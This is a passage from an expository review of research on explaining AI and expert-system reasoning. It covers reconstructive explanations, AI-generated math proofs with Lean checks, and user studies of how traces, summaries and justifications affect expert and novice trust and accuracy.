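Participants who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study can't show whether a short explanation would also raise trust in a faulty one. Self-rated understanding was higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance with six tests. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can put people off.

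The answer to a narrow question can also hide a mistake that affects both options. Suppose the adviser recommends a Chablis, and the diner asks why not a Muscadet. Both wines are white, so the answer might mention only their body. It would leave out the crab, which is a reason for either wine, and the diner would get no hint that the menu file is wrong about the beef.

### A new line of argument

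An explanation can also depart from the trace altogether. In 1992 Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed *reconstructive explanation*, which builds a new line of argument from the facts to the conclusion. Their program, REX, received an expert system's conclusion and some of the information the system had used. It then searched a separate body of knowledge, written for explanation, to find an argument that connected the two.

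In one of their examples, the expert system diagnoses erosion at a concrete dam under excessive load. REX arranges the symptoms into a causal story in which soil washed out from under the dam and broke the drainage pipes. This slowed the drainage, which raised the water pressure under the dam and made it slide. An engineer can follow this story without knowing the order in which the expert system processed the symptoms.

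A reconstructive explanation of the wine choice could skip the classification of courses and give the reason that a heavy red would overpower the delicate taste of crab. This supplies the justification missing from the seven-step proof, although the prover did not use it.

Wick and Thompson defended their approach by comparing it to how human experts explain their conclusions. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then give an orderly account of causes and symptoms, most of which played no part in the diagnosis. Southwick argues that people tend to jump to a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, while an expert system generally searches its knowledge exhaustively, so a report of the search can seem foreign to users in any wording. He suggests one knowledge base for efficient reasoning and another, based on users' concepts, for explanation. He also accepts explanations that aren't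 strictly true if they are useful to the listener, such as telling children about centrifugal force.

The main objection is that the explanation no longer reports what the system did. Swartout and Moore later required explanations to be faithful and argued that a system should generate them from the same knowledge it reasons with. A reconstruction works backwards from the conclusion to find support, so it can make a mistake look well founded. If Tony now serves beef, the remark about delicate crab is as persuasive as before. A developer who reads it may also look for a rule about delicate flavours that the adviser doesn't have.

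How closely an explanation needs to follow the trace depends on what the reader has to judge. A diner advised to order white wine has a good reason to do so if the premises are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how the program reached it. A developer or auditor also has to judge whether the program will be right next time, which requires the actual trace. Wick and Thompson allowed for a compromise, in which the explainer draws on more or less of the system's own reasoning.

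In August 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten mathematical results. Willison (2026) notes that they came with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its unpublished reasoning. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't check the account of how the model found them without the traces. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results, ten of them with summaries of the model's attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) object in *On mass-produced math* to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

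### Proofs to check and proofs to read

Reconstruction is safest in mathematics, because a valid proof supports its theorem no matter how anyone found it. In the 1990s, Huang and Armin Fiedler built PROVERB, which turns machine-generated proofs into English once Huang's method has shortened them. A planner divides the shortened proof into small acts of communication, such as deriving a conclusion from given reasons. The step about subsets becomes something like this:

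> Since *a* is an element of *U*, and *U* is a subset of *F*, *a* is an element of *F*.

PROVERB also selects which reasons to repeat. If the text has just mentioned that *a* is in *U*, the program can replace this reason with "therefore". If the reason appeared much earlier in the proof, the program includes a reminder. Fiedler's later system, P.rex, added dialogue. A user could interrupt to say that a step was too difficult or too detailed, and P.rex would replan the explanation using a model of what that user knew.

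Neither program could mark the clever step for readers, because a formal proof doesn't record that information. A routine substitution and an idea that took decades to find can each take up one line.

The same problem has come back with proofs by AI models. Companies now often publish these proofs both as a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, anyone who trusts the checker can read the 12 formal statements in OpenAI's August release, to make sure they express the intended theorems, instead of 249 pages of argument. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the 372 results in the October release had a complete Lean proof. For the others, readers have to rely more on the prose.

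That prose can be hard to follow. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the August papers dwells on routine preparation and introduces its central idea, a way of aligning quantum states, deep in the text without saying that it is the main point. Yuen didn't gain any understanding from the Lean proof either. OpenAI's staff helped prepare these manuscripts, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so human involvement doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. With the October results, OpenAI promised better exposition in future in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

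OpenAI's next major release, on 26 October, included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a conjecture about waves that Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, explains intuitively that a wave may focus extremely strongly, but only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is far weaker than in the worst case. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension using a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, then published the Lean proof with a prose version by the model.

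For most people, the intuition about waves is enough. A specialist also needs to know what the new equation does and why anyone would think of it, though the Lean checker uses neither. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. On the experts' advice, OpenAI published the local smoothing proof straight away. Another result in the same release disproved a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and 杨 reports that OpenAI invited three specialists to lead in checking, studying and explaining the result.

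This kind of work had already produced an explanation for an earlier result, an OpenAI model's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI recounts that outside mathematicians checked the proof and then wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its background. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says such work is useful in practice because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could apply them to many other things. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI models, if they were happy to do so.

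STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to understand their own papers, so every submission for 2027 needs a video. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that authors can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and may then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on why the problem matters, the key ideas and intuition behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. At least one author must appear in the video and present the work in person, though AI may help with the slides.

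The video supplements the paper, which must contain every claim and proof, and authors may not use the video to correct an error or fill a gap. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rules allow for the fact that expert readers can still need an explanation of a complete proof. The explanation is also a test of the author, so a fluent presentation by a language model wouldn't do. However, viewers can't question a recording, so an author who has rehearsed a good explanation without fully understanding it may not be found out until the conference.

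## Do experts and novices use different explanations?

Expert mathematicians may want an intuitive explanation even when they have a complete proof, so expertise doesn't simply reduce the need for explanations. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that expertise changes what people ask for, and perhaps how easily the answer persuades them. In the older studies, auditors, accountants and business students mostly used rule-based programs for financial decisions. Most of the recent studies are about doctors and lay people who get medical advice from AI.

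### Which kind of explanation persuades people?

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked whether explanations make people accept a program's advice, because there was little evidence that they did. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered traces, justifications and strategic explanations, much the same three kinds that Southwick distinguished. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

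Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Persuasion is also most dangerous in those fields. The experiment measured changes in belief, so a justification that led an auditor to a wrong conclusion would have looked just as effective as one that supported a right one.

Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, linked the content of an explanation to its purpose. In this experiment, 260 students used a simulated expert system to match products with manufacturing processes. The results supported three links:

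- Facts help the user understand what the program is talking about. In the wine adviser, this might be the definition of a seafood course.
- A trace helps the user duplicate the reasoning. A trainee waiter could use the seven steps to choose a wine for oysters.
- A justification helps the user ratify the conclusion, meaning accept it as sound.

Justifications also raised ratings that had little to do with them, such as the system's ease of use. Everett concluded that people's acceptance of an expert system may depend on justifications. But the result is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires, since people who like one feature may rate everything else higher too.

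Everett also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request. The difference suggested that even a single keystroke can affect whether people look at an explanation. Any trace browser that hides the justification behind a click therefore risks users not reading it.

Clinicians seem to respond to justifications in much the same way. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), they accepted a program's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. Neither finding shows that the clinicians accepted the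 right advice.

### What do experts and novices ask for?

Several experiments used FINALYZER, a simulated expert system for assessing loan applications. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, recount that its designers recorded six senior financial analysts thinking aloud about a company's accounts, and based the program's reasoning on theirs. Seven people with training in accounting or finance tried the program, and none of them noticed that it was a simulation. Users could ask for six kinds of explanation:

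| Question | About one of the program's conclusions | About a concept, such as a financial ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How | How did the program reach it? | What is its definition? |
| Why | Why is it relevant and important? | Why is it useful and important? |
| Strategic | How does it relate to the other conclusions and the goal? | How does it relate to other concepts in the task? |

The explanations in the middle column come from the reasoning trace, and the "deep" explanations on the right supply general knowledge of the field.

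*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) compared the explanation requests of 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students working on a realistic financial analysis problem. How questions made up a much higher share of the professionals' requests than of the students', and Why or Strategic questions made up a lower share. A professional presumably knows why a lender cares about a company's cash, but may want to see how the program judged it.

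Mao also compared two versions of the program that presented the same information, one with hypertext links and the other with ordinary text. With links, both experts and novices requested more deep explanations, and decisions were significantly more accurate. How explanations rose from about 28 to 42 per cent of the deep explanations requested. People's apparent preferences therefore depend partly on which explanations are easy to reach, so clicks logged in one interface may be a poor guide to what the same people would want from another.

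Users can also make the same request for different reasons. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed what users said as they thought aloud, and found that they asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. A definition would help a student puzzled by an unfamiliar term, but not a loan officer puzzled by a conclusion that contradicts years of experience.

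In another experiment, 146 insolvency professionals used a fully working program while making a complex judgement. The 64 experts were partners and managers, and the 82 novices held more junior posts. While users were entering information, the program offered *feedforward* explanations of how the pieces were related. After making its recommendation, it offered *feedback* explanations. Novices used more feedforward explanations, and experts used more feedback explanations. Novices also requested more definitions and other factual knowledge, while experts requested more information about procedures.

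These results fit a theory by the psychologist John Anderson, which Nah and Benbasat use to explain such differences. Learners start with *declarative knowledge* (knowing that something is the case) and gradually turn it into *procedural knowledge* (knowing how to do something). Novices need facts about the task before they can follow a procedure. Experts already know the procedure, so the theory does not obviously explain their requests. They may want to compare the program's method with their own, which would also explain why they wait for the recommendation.

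Most programs explain their reasoning only after they have answered, so the explanation may come too late for novices. If the wine adviser asks a diner to choose between a seafood course and a shellfish course, the diner needs to know the difference before choosing.

### Are experts harder to persuade?

Nah and Benbasat tested whether FINALYZER influenced experts less than novices. The experts were 18 professionals who regularly made commercial loan decisions and averaged 13 years of relevant experience. The novices were 27 business students with training in accounting. Each person first rated a company's financial health from 1 to 10 on six questions. They then used the program in groups of three and agreed on a set of ratings. Finally, each person rated the company alone again.

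Nah and Benbasat compared each group's ratings with those agreed by the six analysts behind the program. If G is a group's rating on a question and S is the analysts' rating, the total distance is

D = |G₁ − S₁| + |G₂ − S₂| + … + |G₆ − S₆|

A lower number means that the group ended up closer to the analysts.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the analysts' ratings | 6.8 | 4.9 |
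| Distance between the group's ratings and its members' later individual ratings | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Perceived usefulness of the program | 4.7 | 5.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The groups had started at about the same distance from the analysts, and the novices moved 4.3 points closer, while the experts moved 1.7. The final gap of 1.9 points is spread over six questions, so it averages only about a third of a point per question.

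Nah and Benbasat think that the experts evaluated the program more critically partly because they had a personal stake in their own opinions and defended them. But one expert they quote raised a good objection. The program had concluded that the company was accepting a lower asset turnover (sales relative to assets) in return for a higher profit margin. The expert called this "a dangerous conclusion", because the higher margin might have come from a better computer and the lower turnover from bad management. The expert accepted both facts but rejected the connection between them, which a reader can do only if the program displays that connection.

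The experiment can't distinguish stubbornness from good judgement because it treats the analysts' opinion as correct. If the loan officers knew better, the novices who followed the program made worse decisions. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of explanations, since every group had them. Nah and Benbasat report that in their earlier experiment, published in 2000, groups changed their judgements mainly because of the explanations and less because of the program's analyses.

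Explanations can influence experts too. In the insolvency experiment, experts who used feedback explanations were more likely to follow the recommendation, and the effect grew as they used more explanations. The explanations may have convinced them, but experts who were already inclined to agree may also have read more. If the recommendation was sound, following it was a success, but the adherence measure doesn't show whether the recommendation was sound.

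### Do experts only want the gist?

One explanation for these differences comes from *fuzzy-trace theory*, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed. It distinguishes precise *verbatim* representations from *gist* representations, which capture the essential meaning. For the wine recommendation, the verbatim version would be the seven steps, and the gist would be that crab goes with white wine.

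*Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* (Mombini, Tulu and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to an app that advises clinicians on chronic wounds. Earlier research had suggested that only novices like explanations based on rule traces. The paper proposed that experts want them too, but in a different form. Novices would prefer a "verbose" version with detailed rules, and experts would prefer a short version with the gist.

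The paper's example of a verbose explanation is that if a wound is on the sole of the foot, has no dead tissue and isn't very small, the clinician must take pressure off it. Its example of a gist explanation is that this wound has recently been cleaned and relieved of pressure. The first states a general rule and the second describes one patient, so they differ in more than their level of detail. If experts preferred the gist explanation, it might be because they already knew the rule and wanted to know about the patient.

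The theory could also support the opposite advice. Mombini and colleagues point out that it explains why people can get the facts right and still miss what the facts mean. A nurse new to wound care might apply every condition in a long rule correctly without seeing that the point is to let the foot heal. That nurse needs the gist at least as much as the specialist does, and may be less able to work it out.

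Mombini and colleagues planned to show wound images to at least 30 nurses, including chronic wound specialists and nurses with little experience of such wounds, along with guideline excerpts, verbose rules or gist rules. The team's next paper, *An Explainable Machine Learning Model for Chronic Wound Management Decisions* (Mombini, Tulu and colleagues, 2021), instead explains its model's decisions by showing how much each feature of the wound contributed. A dissertation on a very similar app, *Design and Development of a Clinical Decision Support System Using Machine Learning* (2024), reports a usability test with six nurses. Neither lists the planned comparison among its findings, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

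Research on teaching provides some indirect support. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) describes the *expertise reversal effect*, in which a teaching method that helps beginners becomes less effective as they gain expertise. An explanation of every step might therefore help a novice and slow down an expert. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) applies a similar idea to error messages for programmers, comparing concise messages with longer ones that discuss what the programmer probably intended, what they may have misunderstood and how to reason about the fault.

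But beginners don't always want the longer version. The study of programming assignments also cites research on automatic repair that found novices often struggled to interpret suggested fixes, perhaps because the fixes could look very different from their own code. Students tended to value being shown where the error was more than being given a complete repair.

### How much of a proof do people want to see?

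Blom and colleagues tested preferences directly, using the layered explanations described earlier. They recruited 123 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and kept the answers of 111. The participants played analysts deciding whether to tell their team about a program's prediction, such as a blizzard or illegal fishing. They saw two explanations side by side, one more detailed than the other, and rated both from 1 to 7.

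People usually preferred the more detailed version, but it depended on what the extra detail was. The table gives average ratings, with the shorter version first:

| What the longer version adds | I understand why | It is complete | It is satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference rules and background knowledge | 5.34 → 6.44 | 4.90 → 6.39 | 4.95 → 6.24 |
| Background knowledge only | 6.00 → 6.23 | 5.80 → 6.09 | 5.77 → 5.71 |
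| Repetition and simple logical steps | 5.73 → 5.84 | 5.35 → 5.89 | 5.57 → 5.14 |

Only the first comparison shows a large benefit across all three ratings. Much of that benefit seems to come from the inference rules in the footnotes, because they showed how the facts were connected. One participant found an explanation of fog disjointed without them. Readers could perhaps have worked out the connections themselves, but the ratings suggest that they preferred to have them stated.

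Participants appreciated some background knowledge, such as information about humidity in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma, but not being told that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25. The complete trace was often repetitive. For the blizzard, it stated each of four weather forecasts twice, then combined them one at a time before reaching its conclusion. When comparing the complete trace with the version without such steps, 65 per cent of participants said the complete trace contained no additional helpful information. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference between the ratings for this pair, but their detailed results favour the complete trace on both completeness and sufficient detail (p = 0.018 for each).

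Five people with a defence background repeated the study with the maritime examples. They also generally preferred more detail, which doesn't fit well with the idea that experts want the gist. One needed the program's definition of illegal fishing, because it includes transferring a catch to another vessel without permission. Most of the others used the rules to confirm what they already thought was obvious. Five people are too few for a statistical comparison, and they didn't necessarily work in the maritime field.

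The side-by-side format probably raised the ratings of the longer explanations. A reader who sees a useful rule in one version will notice that the other lacks it, but might have been content with the short version alone. The participants also only rated the explanations. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested whether the extra rules helped participants decide which predictions to believe.

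### What happens when doctors and lay people get the same kind of help?

The largest recent comparison is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They then did the same with help from an image-recognition model that classified ten of the 12 photographs correctly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

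The explanations by GPT-4V were post-hoc, because a different model had made the prediction. They had the largest effect on lay people's accuracy, for better and for worse:

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
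| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall figure depends on how often the AI is right. If a is that share, then

overall change = a × gain when right − (1 − a) × loss when wrong

With ten correct predictions out of 12, this gives the 7.7 points in the last row, allowing for rounding. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanation would lower average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61 per cent of the time. For the bare prediction, the threshold is about 63 per cent. Written explanations raised average accuracy the most in this test, but they also led to more mistakes, which could include a missed melanoma, in the cases where people needed to overrule the AI.

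Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, a written explanation also made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain appeared largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points), although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.27). Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy.

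Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. They argue that a lay person uses the explanation to form a belief, while a physician compares it with a diagnosis they already have in mind. This is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their score stays the same. The lay people were right about 70 per cent of the time on their own, so bad advice could lower their scores much more.

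Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more "deferential" than the physicians. They classed people as deferential if they got every case wrong where the AI was wrong. This includes anyone who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong unaided, so the measure partly reflects skill at dermatology. That could also help explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any AI advice.

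Written explanations seemed to add the least to physicians' accuracy, but they were the best for calibration. The correlation between physicians' confidence and whether they were right rose from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 with written explanations. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or refer the patient.

Even physicians were more deferential to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first.

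Other studies found that medical training offers less protection. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none, and explanations in words led them to rely too much on the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each one supported its answer:

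| When the physician and the model disagreed | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

These physicians trusted the model's advice much more when a source seemed to support it, whether the advice was good or bad. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who were already leaning towards the model's answer may have been more willing to judge its source supportive. But when they thought a source backed a wrong answer, they resisted the answer only about a third of the time. The sources, which are meant to help readers check a claim, may have reassured these physicians instead.

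There is less evidence about showing experts a full reasoning trace. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) analysed traces from conversations with patients and found that the model's confidence increased over time but wasn't associated with accuracy. The researchers concluded that merely giving physicians such traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses, a prediction that would need an experiment with physicians to confirm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* instead tested traces on high school graduates who lacked the expertise to solve the problems themselves.

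Expertise seems to help people notice some errors. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with the help of an AI assistant. Novices asked it more questions, while experts relied more on what they knew and were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted only six studies that measured whether explanations make clinicians' work safer. Two of them found a benefit and two found harm. Of the 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decision-making, 23 reported a benefit. Of the 33 that measured whether clinicians could understand the explanations, 25 reported a benefit. In one of the other eight, clinicians' actual comprehension often differed from how well they thought they understood.

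### Expert in what?

"Expert" meant something different in almost every study:

| Study | Experts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Mao | Experienced financial professionals | Accounting students |
| Insolvency experiment | Partners and managers | Junior insolvency professionals |
| Nah and Benbasat | Commercial loan officers | Business students trained in accounting |
| Blom and colleagues | People with a defence background | Crowd workers |
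| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Medical students and, on an easier task, lay people |

The junior insolvency professionals knew far more about their task than the lay people knew about melanoma, so a result about one group of "novices" may not apply to the other. Experts can also struggle with tasks in their own field. The primary care physicians were medical experts, but they failed to identify most of the skin conditions in the photographs.

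All the experts in the table knew something about the subject, but none of these studies selected people for knowing how the program worked. The experts in ReTrace's pilot study, by contrast, specialised in machine learning or visualisation. A machine learning researcher may understand how a language model generates its trace and still miss a dangerous drug dose in it. A doctor might spot the dose immediately but mistake the trace for a faithful record of how the model chose it.

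The older findings on expert systems only partly carry over to language models. Experts will probably still ask how a program reached its conclusion, and novices will still need to know what the terms mean. But when a loan officer asked an expert system how it had reached a decision, it could show the rules it had applied. A language model may give a plausible account of rules it never used, and knowing a lot about loans doesn't help anyone detect that.

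There are some errors that neither kind of expert can detect. A sommelier can judge whether white wine suits seafood, and a developer can trace the proof back to the menu file, but only someone who has been in Tony's kitchen recently knows that the dish is now beef.

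## Do full traces or summaries help people judge an AI's answer?

People often read an AI's reasoning to judge an answer they can't check themselves. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps them less than they might expect. In the largest experiment, summaries raised people's trust but not their scores. Full traces were associated with lower scores in that experiment and slightly better judgements in another, but both results have serious weaknesses. Links to sources protected people from wrong answers better than explanations did.

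### Solving logic problems with a chatbot

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In one problem, participants had to choose which of five statements most resembled Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Beside each problem was a chatbot, which they had to consult at least once and could question as often as they liked before choosing their own answer.

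One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third group saw a full trace first, and saw the answer only if they pressed a button. The researchers picked problems on which the models scored 5 out of 10 on their own, so people who always followed the chatbot could expect to get about half of them wrong.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
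|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in their own answers (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The first two groups are the easiest to compare, because both used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the AI significantly more (p = 0.011), but the tiny difference between the two groups' scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The researchers had predicted that both summaries and full traces would improve scores.

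The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret because the experiment can't separate the effects of a long trace, a different model and a hidden answer. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full trace, so this group used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored equally well on the chosen problems, but they may have differed in how clearly they wrote and how convincing their wrong arguments were. This group also had the button, which Fernandes and colleagues added to make people engage with the trace before they saw the answer. They argue that it should have helped this group if anything. But it also let people finish a problem without ever seeing the answer, and those who did would lose a point whenever the model was right and they weren't.

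The same problem affects the findings on overconfidence. All three groups overestimated how many problems they had solved, and people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. The full-trace group overestimated the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group, but only because it solved fewer problems. The two groups' estimates were practically identical. Anything that lowered the full-trace group's scores, including the other model or the button, would therefore have made it look more overconfident.

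Fernandes and colleagues also looked for what might explain the overestimation. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, and their interest and excitement predicted overestimation better than trust did. But people rated the chatbot only after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more as a result.

How participants said they worked may explain why the reasoning didn't help more. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent said they mostly took their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28 per cent in the summary group. Only 21 per cent of the full-trace group and 29 per cent of the summary group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down" and make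 it shorter.

The models were right on five problems and wrong on five, so if a summary made people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, the average score wouldn't change. To detect this, researchers have to count how often people accept each kind of answer separately.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, reports an experiment that did this. The researchers used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who were likely to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw each of these:

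- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation arguing that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two kinds of explanation. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
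|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58 of 96 | 52 of 96 | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 65 of 96 | 45 of 96 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, can be calculated from the first two columns. People who saw the full trace accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust was 54 ÷ 129, or 41.9 per cent. For those who saw the two-sided explanation, it was 45 ÷ 110, or 40.9 per cent. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have a false trust of 50 per cent, and the answer-only group did only slightly better.

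*Graphionale* (2026), a study of diagrams of AI reasoning, instead measures *over-trust*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow. The over-trust rate for the two-sided explanation is 45 ÷ 96, or 46.9 per cent. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. People who saw only the argument for an answer had less false trust than people who saw no explanation (43.9 and 47.3 per cent) but more over-trust (58.0 and 54.2 per cent), because they accepted a few more wrong answers and many more right ones.

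Palod and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than these figures support. They write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows the highest false trust for the answer alone. They also say only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But people shown the summary also accepted more right answers (66 per cent instead of 60) and fewer wrong ones (51 per cent instead of 54). The full trace improved both too, though it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points.

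The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. On overall accuracy, it tied with the two-sided explanation. The trace looks better in these results than in the paper's abstract, which says that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

None of this is firm evidence for traces either. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is roughly 14 percentage points either way, and it may be larger because each person made several judgements. The full trace and the two-sided explanation differ by only seven points, as do the two-sided explanation and the answer alone. The trace's 15-point advantage on right answers would be barely significant in a simple test, but there are many pairs of conditions to compare, and one or two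 could easily differ that much by chance.

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They answered yes 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided argument, 72 per cent for the two-sided one, 64 per cent for the summary and 57 per cent for the full trace. The lay readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues also rated the raw trace lowest. In this study, though, participants judged answers as well with the full trace as with anything else.

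Participants judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful. They accepted 87 per cent of those answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent accepted and 67 per cent judged correctly when they called the trace unhelpful. A trace that seems clear might make people careless. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

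### Arguing both sides

Palod and colleagues produced a two-sided explanation by giving DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer. They asked it why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each. They compare this to academic peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides.

In one problem, R1 correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer goes through the calculation. The argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, forgetting to halve a result, or calculating one part as −1 instead of 1, which would give π²/4 + 2. R1 made none of these mistakes. A reader who can do the calculation can dismiss them, but other readers learn only that mistakes are possible.

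In the wine adviser example, the argument for white wine would be that Tony's Specialty is crab and white goes with seafood. A good argument against it would be that the menu file is a year old, so the dish may have changed. The diner could then ask the waiter whether it has. A model that didn't know the file's age might say only that menus sometimes change, which is true of every restaurant.

Participants who saw two-sided explanations accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as the group that saw no explanation, so the explanations didn't make people more sceptical overall. Participants who saw them accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones, which accounts for the whole improvement of 14 correct judgements.

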